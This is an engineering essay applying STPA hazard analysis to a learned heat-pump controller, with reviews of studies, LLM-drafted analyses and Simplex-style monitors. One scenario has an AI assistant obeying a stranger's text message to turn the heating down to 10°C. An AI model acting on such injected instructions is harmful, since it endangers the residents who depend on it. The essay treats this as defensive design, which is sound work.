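An unsafe control action is a command that, given or withheld in a certain context, leads to a hazard. The analyst considers each command in four forms, so the eight commands in the table above give 32 combinations. Some will be harmless, and others will produce several entries. The entries for the learned controller's command to pause the compressor might look like this.

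| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not pause the compressor when the room is above 28°C | Hot room |
| Given in the wrong context | The controller pauses the compressor when the room is below 17°C and someone is at home | Cold room |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller starts the evening pause before it has warmed the house | Cold room |
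| Stopped too soon | The controller ends the pause at the moment when power returns after a power cut | Load jump |
| Applied too long | The controller continues the pause after the room has cooled to 17°C, with someone at home | Cold room |

Two correct commands can cause harm if they are given in the wrong order. On a 0°C evening, a house that the pump warms to 22°C before pausing at five o'clock is still at 18°C at ten, while a house that starts the pause at 20°C has fallen to 16.4°C.

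Each entry has to state its context, because the same pause can be safe on one evening and dangerous on another. If it is −12°C outside, the pump cannot warm the house above 18°C, and a five-hour pause then lets the room cool to below 13°C, even with every window shut. Limiting all pauses to five hours would therefore not protect the resident, but ending the pause when the room cools to 17°C would, as long as the thermometer is right and the pump has enough power. The analyst gets the 17°C rule by inverting the last entry in the table.

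The context must also describe the actual state of the house, not the state the controller has registered. An entry such as "the controller pauses the compressor because its thermometer reads too high" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes. Causes belong in the fourth step, where the analyst will also look for others.

For commands that specify a quantity, the analyst also considers whether the quantity could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For example, the controller can order the compressor to run at the right time but at half the speed the house needs.

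Leveson and Thomas warn against removing an entry because a safeguard already exists. The family may own a plug-in heater, but it could be broken or in the attic. The analyst assumes the worst case first and judges the safeguards later.

The four forms resemble the guide words of a HAZOP, but the analyst compares each command with the hazards rather than with the designers' intention. The heat pump's designers intended it to pause from five until ten every evening, even at −12°C. A HAZOP team would find no deviation in a pause at that temperature, but it belongs in the table above.

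### Step 4: causal scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may break, its rules may be wrong, another controller may send it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality. To include attacks, Leveson and Thomas add only the question of how an adversary could cause the same situation.

The analyst writes each explanation as a scenario, a short account of how one event leads to the next. A list of causes such as "sensor fault" or "loss of power" would not show how they combine, and would reduce the analysis to an FMEA.

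In the scenario with the sensor in sunlight, it is a clear winter afternoon and 0°C outside. At three o'clock the low sun reaches the thermometer and adds five degrees to its reading. The room has warmed to 21.3°C on its way to 22°C, but the controller's process model shows 26.3°C, so the compressor stays off for the last two hours before the pause. When the pause begins at five, the sun has gone and the room is at 19.7°C instead of 22°C. Without more heat it would fall to about 16°C by ten. The rule that ends the pause at 17°C would take effect at about twenty to nine, because by then the thermometer is in the shade and reads correctly. But if someone has put a lamp next to the thermometer, the reading stays wrong all evening, and the rule fails along with the normal control because it uses the same reading.

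In the price feed scenario, the retailer sends out a file once a day with the next day's prices. One Monday the new file does not arrive, so the pumps keep using Sunday's prices. Sunday was windy, and electricity was cheapest at six in the evening. Monday is cold and still, and the grid has little power to spare at six, but all the pumps start heating then. They would also have acted together with the correct prices, but the grid operator could have used those prices to predict it.

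A missing file is fairly easy to detect. If the retailer's server sends Sunday's file again, the pumps receive data in the correct format at the expected hour, so the controller has to check which day the prices are for. The remedy can also cause a load jump if every pump drops the old prices and returns to steady heating at midnight.

In the third scenario, the assistant reads a text message from a stranger saying that the family has gone away and the heating should go down to 10°C. The assistant sends this target to the controller as a valid command. The controller responds the same way whether the command came from an attack, a programming error or a sentence the assistant misheard.

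It is better to assume that the assistant has already followed such a message and test whether the controller rejects the resulting command, because that one test covers every possible message. Sending the assistant many such messages and counting how often it obeys is less reliable. An assistant that follows one message in 50 would still refuse 100 in a row about 13% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. The controller would still accept a target of 17°C, so the family of a frail resident should be able to raise the lower limit.

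In the fourth scenario, which involves no attacker and no wrong data, a storm cuts power to all 100,000 homes for five hours on a 0°C evening, and their living rooms cool from 20°C to 16.4°C. When power returns, every controller correctly detects a cold room and runs its compressor at full speed. The load rises by 200 megawatts within seconds, which could cause a second power cut. Grid operators can reconnect one district at a time, but even a district with 10,000 of these homes would add 20 megawatts at once, twice the limit.

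The random delay of up to half an hour that would spread out the 10 p.m. restart would also help here, and each house would cool by only about a third of a degree. But the delays have to differ between homes. Software usually calculates random numbers from a starting value, often the time on the clock. If the power cut resets every pump's clock to the same moment, all the pumps calculate the same delay and start together. The pump's serial number would be a safer starting value.

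The analyst also has to consider safe commands that have no effect. Suppose the controller orders full speed while thick frost covers the outdoor coil, so little heat reaches the house. If the controller treats its command as carried out, it will wait for the room to warm up. Leveson and Thomas describe this assumption as a common flaw, especially where the controller gets no feedback about whether a command has worked.

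The maker can now turn each scenario into a requirement that somebody can test.

| Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in sunlight | The room stays at 17°C or above even if the thermometer reads up to five degrees too high | Warm the thermometer with a lamp in a test house, once suddenly and once over several hours |
| Stale price feed | The controller ignores prices for any other day and changes to steady heating after a random delay of up to 30 minutes | Send yesterday's file again; on another day, send nothing |
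| False message | The controller refuses any target from the assistant outside 17°C to 23°C | Send a target of 10°C from the assistant's own account |
| Restart after a power cut | Each compressor waits for a random time of up to 30 minutes, and the delays differ between homes | Start 10,000 simulated pumps with identical clocks; no more than 500 compressors may start in any minute |
| Frost on the coil | The controller detects within 30 minutes that the house is getting less than half the heat it ordered | Cover the coil and order full speed |

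The limit of 500 compressors comes from the load hazard. Ten megawatts is the load of 5,000 compressors at full power, which is 5% of all the pumps, and 5% of 10,000 is 500. With properly random delays, about 333 would start in an average minute, so a good design should pass easily. A design whose delays were all the same would fail at once.

The requirement for the thermometer lets the maker choose the solution, such as putting a second thermometer in another room or comparing the reading with the temperature of the water returning from the radiators. The test includes a slow change because a check that looks only for sudden jumps would miss the gradual effect of the sun moving across a wall.

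### Probabilities, completeness and the dynamics of the loop

Random delays make the load rise more slowly after a power cut, but they don't reduce the level it reaches. At full power, the pumps need almost eight hours to bring the rooms back to 20°C. During this time they draw 200 megawatts, compared with 133 before the cut, and the operator of a damaged grid may not have the extra 67. The maker could limit each compressor to 1.5 kilowatts, which would reduce the load to 150 megawatts. But the rooms would then take about two and three-quarter hours to return to 17°C, instead of 70 minutes.

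STPA reveals this conflict between the cold room and the grid but does not settle it. To settle it, the maker would need to know how likely a second power cut is and how many frail people live in the homes, and STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by how probable and severe failures are. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random with a known frequency. They add that engineers on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards with plausible causes as extremely unlikely.

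NASA's experience is a warning against giving up numerical risk estimates altogether. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. The result discouraged NASA from calculating such risks until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and in the meantime it relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities. The estimate may well have been too pessimistic, since every crew that flew to the Moon returned. But by stopping these calculations, NASA also lost a way of deciding which danger to deal with first.

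The maker can combine the methods. Utilities keep records of power cuts, so a fault tree could give a reasonable estimate of how often a five-hour cut will fall on a freezing evening. Nobody has comparable records for future attack messages, so a firm limit in the controller is more useful there than a guess at the probability. The SAE standard has an appendix on STPA and risk estimation, according to MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025).

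The analysis does not prove that the list of hazards or scenarios is complete either. Leveson and Thomas call the four forms of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is plausible because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong for the situation, start at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. But the claim does not cover the contexts. Ten yes-or-no facts about a house, such as whether anyone is at home, make 1,024 contexts for each form, and the analyst can include only facts that somebody has thought of.

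The result also depends on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, expect that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which let others check an analyst's judgements but do not remove the need for them. The control structure above, for instance, has no electric booster heater. If an installer adds one, its controller and the pump's may work against each other in regulating the water temperature, and the analysis will not include that conflict until someone redoes the analysis.

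The analysis also cannot show how a loop behaves over time. Leveson and Thomas point out that a control structure is not an executable model. The heat pump's structure looks the same with the original water thermometer as with the slower learned sensor that made the loop unstable. An analyst may well foresee the controller reacting to old readings and write a requirement that limits their age, but the limit has to be calculated from the mathematics of the loop. With a gain of 0.8 and one check every five minutes, a reading may be five minutes old but not ten.

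## Hazard analysis of learned components and attacks, and how well it works

An analyst can work out when pausing the heat pump's compressor would be dangerous, even without knowing how the controller decides to pause it. The first three steps of STPA therefore work much the same way for a learned controller as for a conventional one. The fourth step is harder for a learned controller because the analyst has to explain why it would give a dangerous command.

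### What the analyst can no longer read

An analyst can read a conventional thermostat's code to find out how it could leave a room cold. The heat pump's model, whose training data stop at −5°C, is harder to explain. On a night of −12°C, it may still forecast the 5 kilowatts that the house needs at −5°C. The pump then runs below its maximum of 6 kilowatts when it should run at full power, and the room gets colder than it has to. This mistake lies in the model's thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an engineer could not find it by reading the code or inspecting the weights one by one.

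The process model is just as hard to interpret, because the analyst knows which inputs the learned model receives but not how it combines them. Cold hours are mostly at night, so the model may have learned to rely more on the time of day than on the temperature. Its forecast would then be too low on an unusually cold afternoon, even if every input was correct.

The maker's overnight update can change the controller's behaviour without changing the control structure diagram. The losses, hazards and constraints still apply, but a scenario that explained the old version's behaviour may be wrong for the new one. Tests of the controller's commands are more likely to stay valid after retraining than explanations of its behaviour. For example, the maker can send yesterday's price file to every new version and check that the controller ignores it.

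### Adding the training process to the analysis

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 studies, selected from 144, that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Driverless road vehicles were the most common subject, and 17 of the studies changed the method or combined it with another. Of the 31, 29 analysed only the system in operation, and none examined the inner workings of the learned component. A model's error may come from a decision about its training data or design, which such an analysis can miss even when it identifies the dangerous command that resulted.

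Their own procedure, DeepSTPA, keeps the usual steps but enlarges the control structure:

1. The analyst lists the losses as usual.
2. The analyst draws control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. The developers are controllers here, and test results are part of their feedback.
3. The analyst divides the model into its layers and treats what each layer passes on as a control action.
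4. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions in the usual four forms, with extra labels such as "incomplete" and "perturbed" for problems typical of machine learning.
5. The analyst traces each problem in operation back to a development decision and writes a requirement.

Qi and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error from rewards. One unsafe action they identified was a developer writing a reward function that left out a secondary goal. Another was a network layer that scans its input through small windows, which might use windows that are too large and lose detail. Their requirements included more varied training data and a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones.

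The enlarged view of development looks useful. For the heat pump, it would add a data team whose command is to approve the training data, and an analyst would soon ask what happens if the team approves data with no nights below −5°C. The division into layers is less convincing, because the size of a window is a design choice that may cause a bad command, and Leveson and Thomas leave causes to the fourth step. A requirement to use more varied data is also hard to test, because it does not specify how varied the data must be.

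Qi and colleagues rate their own method, DeepSTPA, as finding hazards "comprehensively" and STPA as finding them "partially", but they also rate DeepSTPA as more difficult and time-consuming. A more detailed diagram will nearly always produce a longer list of hazards, and the comparison does not establish whether finding the extra ones would have prevented a crash.

### Case studies from medicine, image generation and policing

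*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines how much STPA has to change for AI. It analyses three real systems and draws three control diagrams for each, covering development as well as use.

| System | Learned part | One unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert for premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | The data team selects variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion |
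| Automatic insulin dosing, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | The pump does not release enough insulin at a given time |
| Image generation for video storyboards | Text-to-image models | Developers set a safety filter's threshold badly |

The sepsis example is a useful finding. The alert is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. If the training data include signs that a doctor was already worried, the model can score well in tests by relying on those signs, but give little warning in use.

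The same alert can also be feedback in the control structure if doctors are free to ignore it, or a control on what they do if the hospital requires them to act on it. Elsewhere, the analysis showed that feedback was missing between the people who collect a dataset and those who later train a model on it.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that the method's main concepts and steps apply to AI with a few adaptations. Most of these widen the list of losses, which for the image generator included loss of creativity and diversity. The cases are good evidence that the method is usable, but they don't compare it with another method. The sepsis model is also an easy test of how the method handles opacity, because it is a linear regression and a person can read its weights.

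Hazard analysis can also reveal that a model has the wrong goal. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, analyses a facial recognition system for criminal justice and the risk scores that many American states use when doctors prescribe opioids. The scores are meant to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the models are designed to reduce diversion, meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. Nationally, diversion fell while overdose deaths rose. This doesn't prove that the scores caused any deaths, since the supply of illegal drugs also changed. But testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch, because a model could predict diversion perfectly and still fail to reduce addiction and overdoses.

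Language models raise a different problem because their output is text. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposes STPA for a system that answers officers' questions about military orders more than 100 pages long. Since the answers are not commands, an analyst would probably treat them as feedback that can give the officer a wrong process model.

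### Testing a controller that has no list of commands

The heat pump's controller has recognisable commands, such as pausing the compressor, but a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning may turn sensor readings directly into movements, with no separate command to avoid a tree. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the control structure with mission phases and use experiments to look for the causes of accidents.

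The researchers trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps and divided its flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they listed unsafe actions of the four usual types, such as avoiding a tree too late or too weakly. They then flew the drone past a tree in increasing wind.

| Wind, in metres per second | Flights that succeeded |
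|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, a cluster of three trees also reduced the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to corrections of the wrong size. In response, they added training stages in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but leave the results to later work.

Their results do not support their conclusion that the original drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. At a success rate of 95%, one flight in 20 failed. Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than their safety constraint's minimum of 0.25 metres. The sample is also small. If the true failure rate were 14%, a run of 20 successes would still occur about one time in 20.

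The experiment does show why the hazards have to be identified first. Counting only completed flights would have given the drone a perfect score in still air. The near misses counted as violations because the first step of STPA had set a constraint on distance.

### STPA-Sec and the attacker's choices

William Young and Leveson developed STPA-Sec, a security version of the method, in the early 2010s. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, such as a power cut or a death, then identifies the commands that could lead to them, and only then asks how someone might cause those commands. Many security analyses start instead with a list of threats, such as criminals, hostile states and known techniques, and ask how to stop each one.

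Starting with the loss helps with attacks that nobody expects, because the analyst doesn't have to identify an attacker first. Before October 2026, a French supermarket chain might have struggled to name anyone who would attack its refrigerators. An analyst who started with the loss of the food would still have asked what happens if every shop's controller accepts a higher temperature on the same night.

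Critics object that the method neglects what attackers can do and which route they will choose. Suppose there are three ways to switch off all the heat pumps: a stolen staff password, a flaw in the cloud service and a forged update. If these were random faults, each occurring once in 30 years, the pumps would be switched off about once in ten years, and removing any one cause would cut the risk by a third. But an attacker takes the cheapest route. If using the password costs 20,000 euros, exploiting the cloud flaw 100,000 and forging an update 1 million, making forgery impossible changes nothing, while making the stolen password useless raises the cost of an attack fivefold. STPA-Sec would list all three scenarios but give the maker no reason to start with the password.

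A defender of STPA-Sec can answer that such prices are guesses and can fall quickly when a new tool appears. Limiting how many pumps can change state in one minute protects the grid whichever route the attacker takes, unless the attacker can also change the limit. This argument is persuasive about design, but it doesn't help a manufacturer decide which of 50 weaknesses to fix this month.

Hybrid methods are meant to supply the missing information. Qi and colleagues' survey includes one study that combines STPA with a six-step model of safety and security for driverless cars, and another, on autonomous ships, that combines it with a search for uncontrolled flows of information and energy. For the heat pump, a hybrid could add to each STPA-Sec scenario the access an attacker needs, the likely cost and the number of homes affected, but somebody would have to keep those estimates up to date.

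### Comparisons with older methods

The closest thing to a fair comparison of STPA, FMEA and fault trees is an experiment with 21 students in Stuttgart. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, so that every method was applied to a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, in which they listed safety requirements for the software.

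| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes spent | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the share of requirements and the extra time for STPA were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

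By these averages, the STPA groups wrote about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault-tree groups. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe STPA as less efficient because it took longer, but it also produced a longer list. The STPA groups may have run out of time, since their average was four minutes short of the limit.

The measure of success is weaker than it looks. The three average shares add up to 100%, so they compare the lengths of the lists and don't show how much the lists overlap. Nobody checked the lists against requirements the systems were known to need, so a long list of trivial items would have scored well. The comparison also uses only nine group reports, although 21 people took part.

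A case study from Sweden and Austria, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), applied both methods to a system that brakes a car before a collision and found neither clearly better. One analyst found 22 hazards with STPA, and another found 21 with FMEA. In the paper's detailed list, 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA entries each cover two from FMEA. That leaves 11 hazards found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA. The paper's text instead counts 13 shared hazards, which would leave 9 found only with STPA.

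FMEA and STPA found similar kinds of hazard. FMEA also found software problems, although advocates of STPA often say FMEA cannot. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages. Among the hazards that only one method found, only STPA's included interactions between components. However, each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst.

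Other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* prefers it to functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions go wrong. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard process, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example, and found hazards involving software and people that the standard process had omitted. This is some evidence for STPA, but Leveson invented the method and probably applies it better than others would.

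### How much depends on the analyst

If two competent analysts get very different results from the same method, a comparison of methods may partly reflect differences between analysts. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, had participants apply STPA and two other systems-based methods on two occasions, and measured how consistent their results were and how accurately each method identified risks. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

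CAST, a related method, applies Leveson's accident model to accidents that have already happened. Hulme and Stanton compared it with two rival methods in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, using 30 expert analysts and 180 hours of analysis. Analysts using CAST agreed with each other significantly more, although all three methods again had only weak to moderate scores. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an analysis is right, and Hulme, Stanton and Walker found in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that the same three methods fell short of a reference analysis by experts.

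Experts can miss hazards too. If a participant names a real hazard that is missing from the reference, the scoring counts it as a false alarm, so these studies may underrate the participants somewhat.

Hazard analysis may work better when several people's results are pooled. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* describes a test of an alternative to STPA in which individuals did poorly, but each group's combined results were significantly better. If each analyst independently finds half of the hazards, three analysts together find seven-eighths. Their false alarms also add up, so somebody has to sort the combined list.

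The choice of people may matter even more for learned components. Jatho and colleagues write that their results depend on the team's experts much more than those of a conventional safety analysis would. Their team had machine-learning researchers, an experienced STPA analyst and, for the opioid scores, a sociologist. They found the sociologist's contribution valuable in both analyses.

### Drafts by language models

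A language model can draft a hazard analysis faster than a team can. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, to identify the 1,159 hazards for their hiking app in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. They would not have thought of some of these, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, but several were impractical, and the developers had to choose among them.

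In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their open-source tool on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report a high degree of accuracy. Existing analyses are a convenient standard, but a model that reproduced one perfectly would also reproduce its omissions.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such tools fail, including citing safety standards that do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and giving confident results with no second opinion. The paper's own tool limits some of these errors by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and form of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. For the heat pump, this would produce the same 32 slots that a human analyst considers.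 But the model also drafts the control structure. If it leaves out the booster heater, the tool creates no slots for that heater, and the finished table still looks complete.

Using models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A maker can judge little about quality from these counts without knowing what share of the items are useful, what share are wrong and how many real hazards are missing. The closest figures are for missing items. They come from a test in which models analysed the tool itself, and Tetteh and colleagues counted how many of 29 known safety principles appeared in the results.

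| Models | Principles found | Principles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pair | 26 | 3 (10%) |
| Weaker pair | 15 | 14 (48%) |

The gap between the pairs is large, so the choice of model matters. The miss rates would probably be higher on other systems. The models worked under instructions that encoded the same principles. The scoring program looked for matching words, and its scores agreed only modestly with another language model's judgement.

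Using a second model to check the first takes little effort, but the two may have been trained on largely the same texts and may omit the same hazards. Their analyses are also hard to compare. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two analyses because they used different names for the same controllers.

Wrong items in the model's draft take time to check, but missing ones are more dangerous. At ten minutes each, an engineer would need about 30 hours to check 183 items, and could remove every false one without noticing what is missing. It would be safer for engineers to draw the control structure and write a first list of hazards themselves before seeing the model's draft, because people who start from a finished list may not look for more.

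### Stopping, cost and priorities

STPA has no rule for when to stop. An analyst can always add another context or a more detailed scenario, and the absence of new ideas on a Friday afternoon does not mean that none are left. Comparing two independent analyses gives a rough answer. In Sulaman and colleagues' case, the FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If that analyst also found half of all the hazards there were, the 19 distinct hazards found with FMEA imply a total of 38. The two analysts together found 30, so about eight escaped both. In general,

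estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

The formula, which biologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so eight is probably a minimum. A maker could still agree in advance to keep searching until the estimated number of missing hazards falls below a set share of the total.

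A more practical complaint is that the analysis takes too long. A plant with 200 commands has 800 combinations to consider. At half an hour each, they would take one engineer about ten weeks, before any work on the causal scenarios. Hong and colleagues report that developers of ordinary software seldom use such methods because of the time and expertise they require. The usual reply is to start with a coarse control structure and add detail only where a severe loss is possible. In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA, which is a modest amount of time if the extra requirements were real. However, results from a train door should not be extrapolated to a power grid.

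The lack of priorities is a weakness, and Sulaman and colleagues count it in favour of FMEA. Their version of FMEA rates severity, probability and detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three. The product looks more exact than it is. A catastrophic but very rare hazard rated 5, 1 and 4 gets the same 20 points as a minor, frequent one rated 2, 5 and 2. As they describe their scale, a problem that existing checks are likely to detect also scores higher than one that would go unnoticed, which reverses the normal practice.

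A maker can set many priorities without such scores. A programmer can add a check on the price file's date in an afternoon, and it could prevent a power cut, so the maker should add it whether the chance of that power cut is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Probabilities matter when a safeguard is expensive or makes another hazard worse.

### A study that would settle the main question

All these experiments count hazards or requirements or measure agreement, and none measures accidents. Comparing accident rates between companies that use STPA and those that don't would not show whether STPA prevents accidents either, because the companies that use it may simply be more careful.

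A good first study would collect the original designs of about 40 products whose later incidents are on record, and randomly assign teams to analyze them using an older method, STPA alone, or STPA with a language model's draft. The teams would need to be unfamiliar with the products, and the model's training data would need to exclude them, because its draft might otherwise repeat the recorded incidents. Each team would have the same number of hours. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would count how many of the real incidents it had foreseen and how many of the items it listed were wrong. Sulaman and colleagues propose a similar but smaller study, with teams of three or four analysts and a benchmark list of hazards.

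This would establish whether STPA predicts accidents better. To find out whether it prevents them, researchers would have to assign the method at random to new projects and follow the products in use. Suppose one project in ten has a serious accident within five years, and STPA halves that share. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

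n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

projects, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with an accident. With 10% and 5%, this comes to about 430 projects in each group, more than almost any single company could supply.

Near misses are more frequent than accidents. If 60% of ordinary projects had at least one, and STPA reduced this to 40%, about 95 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A large maker of industrial robots or medical pumps might complete that many over several years. The researchers would have to count near misses from the machines' logs, because engineers who have just completed an STPA may notice and report more of them.

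## Monitors, fallback states and human takeover

No hazard analysis finds every dangerous command, so a product with a learned controller also needs protection against those its engineers missed. A simpler controller or a person can take over, but the takeover has to happen early enough and put the product in a state that is actually safe.

### The Simplex architecture

In a 2001 paper, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller is kept ready to take over from a complex one. The aim is to combine the safety of the simple controller with the abilities of the complex one (Crenshaw, 2008).

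*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller does the normal work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller uses simple, classical methods and may only stop the system. A monitor selects which of the two controls the equipment. In the heat pump, the learned controller would do the normal work. The safe controller could be a plain thermostat that runs the compressor at full speed, and the monitor could be a few lines of code that compare the room temperature with a threshold.

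*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. The thermostat doesn't use prices or forecasts, so it wastes money, but it keeps the room warm. Its code is short enough for an engineer to check every case. Nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller, as long as the monitor switches to the thermostat while it can still keep the room warm enough.

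### When the heat pump has to switch

The hazard analysis used 17°C as the limit for an occupied room. Suppose the maker's medical advisers accept 16°C as the absolute minimum, and the engineers have to decide when the monitor should switch to the backup heat. Without heat, the room cools by 0.5°C an hour. The monitor checks the temperature once an hour, and the backup heat takes an hour to have an effect.

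In the worst case, the room is just above the threshold at one check, so the monitor does nothing. An hour later the room is half a degree colder and the monitor switches. The room then loses another half a degree before the heat arrives. The threshold therefore has to be

floor + cooling rate × (time between checks + time for the backup to act),

which is 16 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 17°C.

| Change to the example | Switch at |
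|---|---|
| None | 17.0°C |
| The monitor checks every five minutes | About 16.5°C |
| The room cools by 1°C an hour | 18.0°C |
| The thermometer may read half a degree too high | 17.5°C |
| The thermometer may read five degrees too high | 22.0°C |

The rule works only if the thermometer is right, or if engineers know its largest error and add it to the threshold. Adding the five-degree error from the sunlight scenario would leave the thermostat in control nearly all the time. It would be better to give the monitor its own thermometer in another part of the room. The monitor should also switch to the thermostat when a reading is missing or old.

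The cooling rate is an assumption too. The house in the example cools by 0.5°C an hour when it is about 4.5°C outside. With the windows open and 0°C outside, it would cool by more than 3°C an hour, and no practical threshold would be high enough. The thermostat also uses the same compressor as the learned controller, so it protects the family from bad commands but not from a broken compressor.

A cautious threshold reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the complex controller can have only as much freedom as engineers can certify for its backup. Their method works out the safe region for the current conditions while the system is running, and chooses among several backups. The heat pump's monitor could similarly adjust its threshold to the outdoor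 temperature. At −12°C outside, the threshold would be about 18.3°C. The pump can't keep this house that warm in such cold, so the thermostat would rightly run it at full power all night.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as the room reached 17°C, the two controllers might alternate all evening, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make a system unstable. One remedy is to switch back only at a higher temperature, such as 18°C. Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the backup controller prevented faults in the learned one from causing harm. Both controllers ran on the same chip, but in isolated sections, so that an attack on the learned controller would not reach the backup.

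### What a monitor can observe

Monitoring the heat pump is easy because a thermometer measures the danger directly. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers harder cases and describes three kinds of monitor.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the range the AI was built for. This is simple for outdoor temperature but difficult for camera images, because "good enough light" has no exact boundary. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One reason, according to the National Academies, is that engineers estimate a detector's error rate using unfamiliar examples they have collected, and they cannot test before deployment whether these resemble those that will occur in use.

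A health monitor checks the AI's internal state, such as its confidence in an answer. Adelard warns against treating that confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. It usually comes from the same model as the answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can make the confidence value wrong too.

A behaviour monitor limits the AI component's output. For example, it could reject any compressor speed that would take the room outside 16°C to 28°C. Narrow limits are easier to verify, but they remove some of the benefit of using AI.

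Adelard doubts that conventional software could usually replace a failed AI component, because a plant that had such software would have little reason to use the AI. It therefore expects a person to take over in most cases. Simplex avoids part of this problem because its backup only has to keep the plant safe. But somebody still has to know which simple action is safe, and this can be hard to determine for a vehicle in traffic.

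### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the causes in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a law firm into one timeline.

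| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel problem and begins a final stop |
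| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The software was designed to keep the taxi stationary after a frontal impact with a person and to pull over after a less severe side impact. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even after a side impact. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the taxi drove on to find a place to stop.

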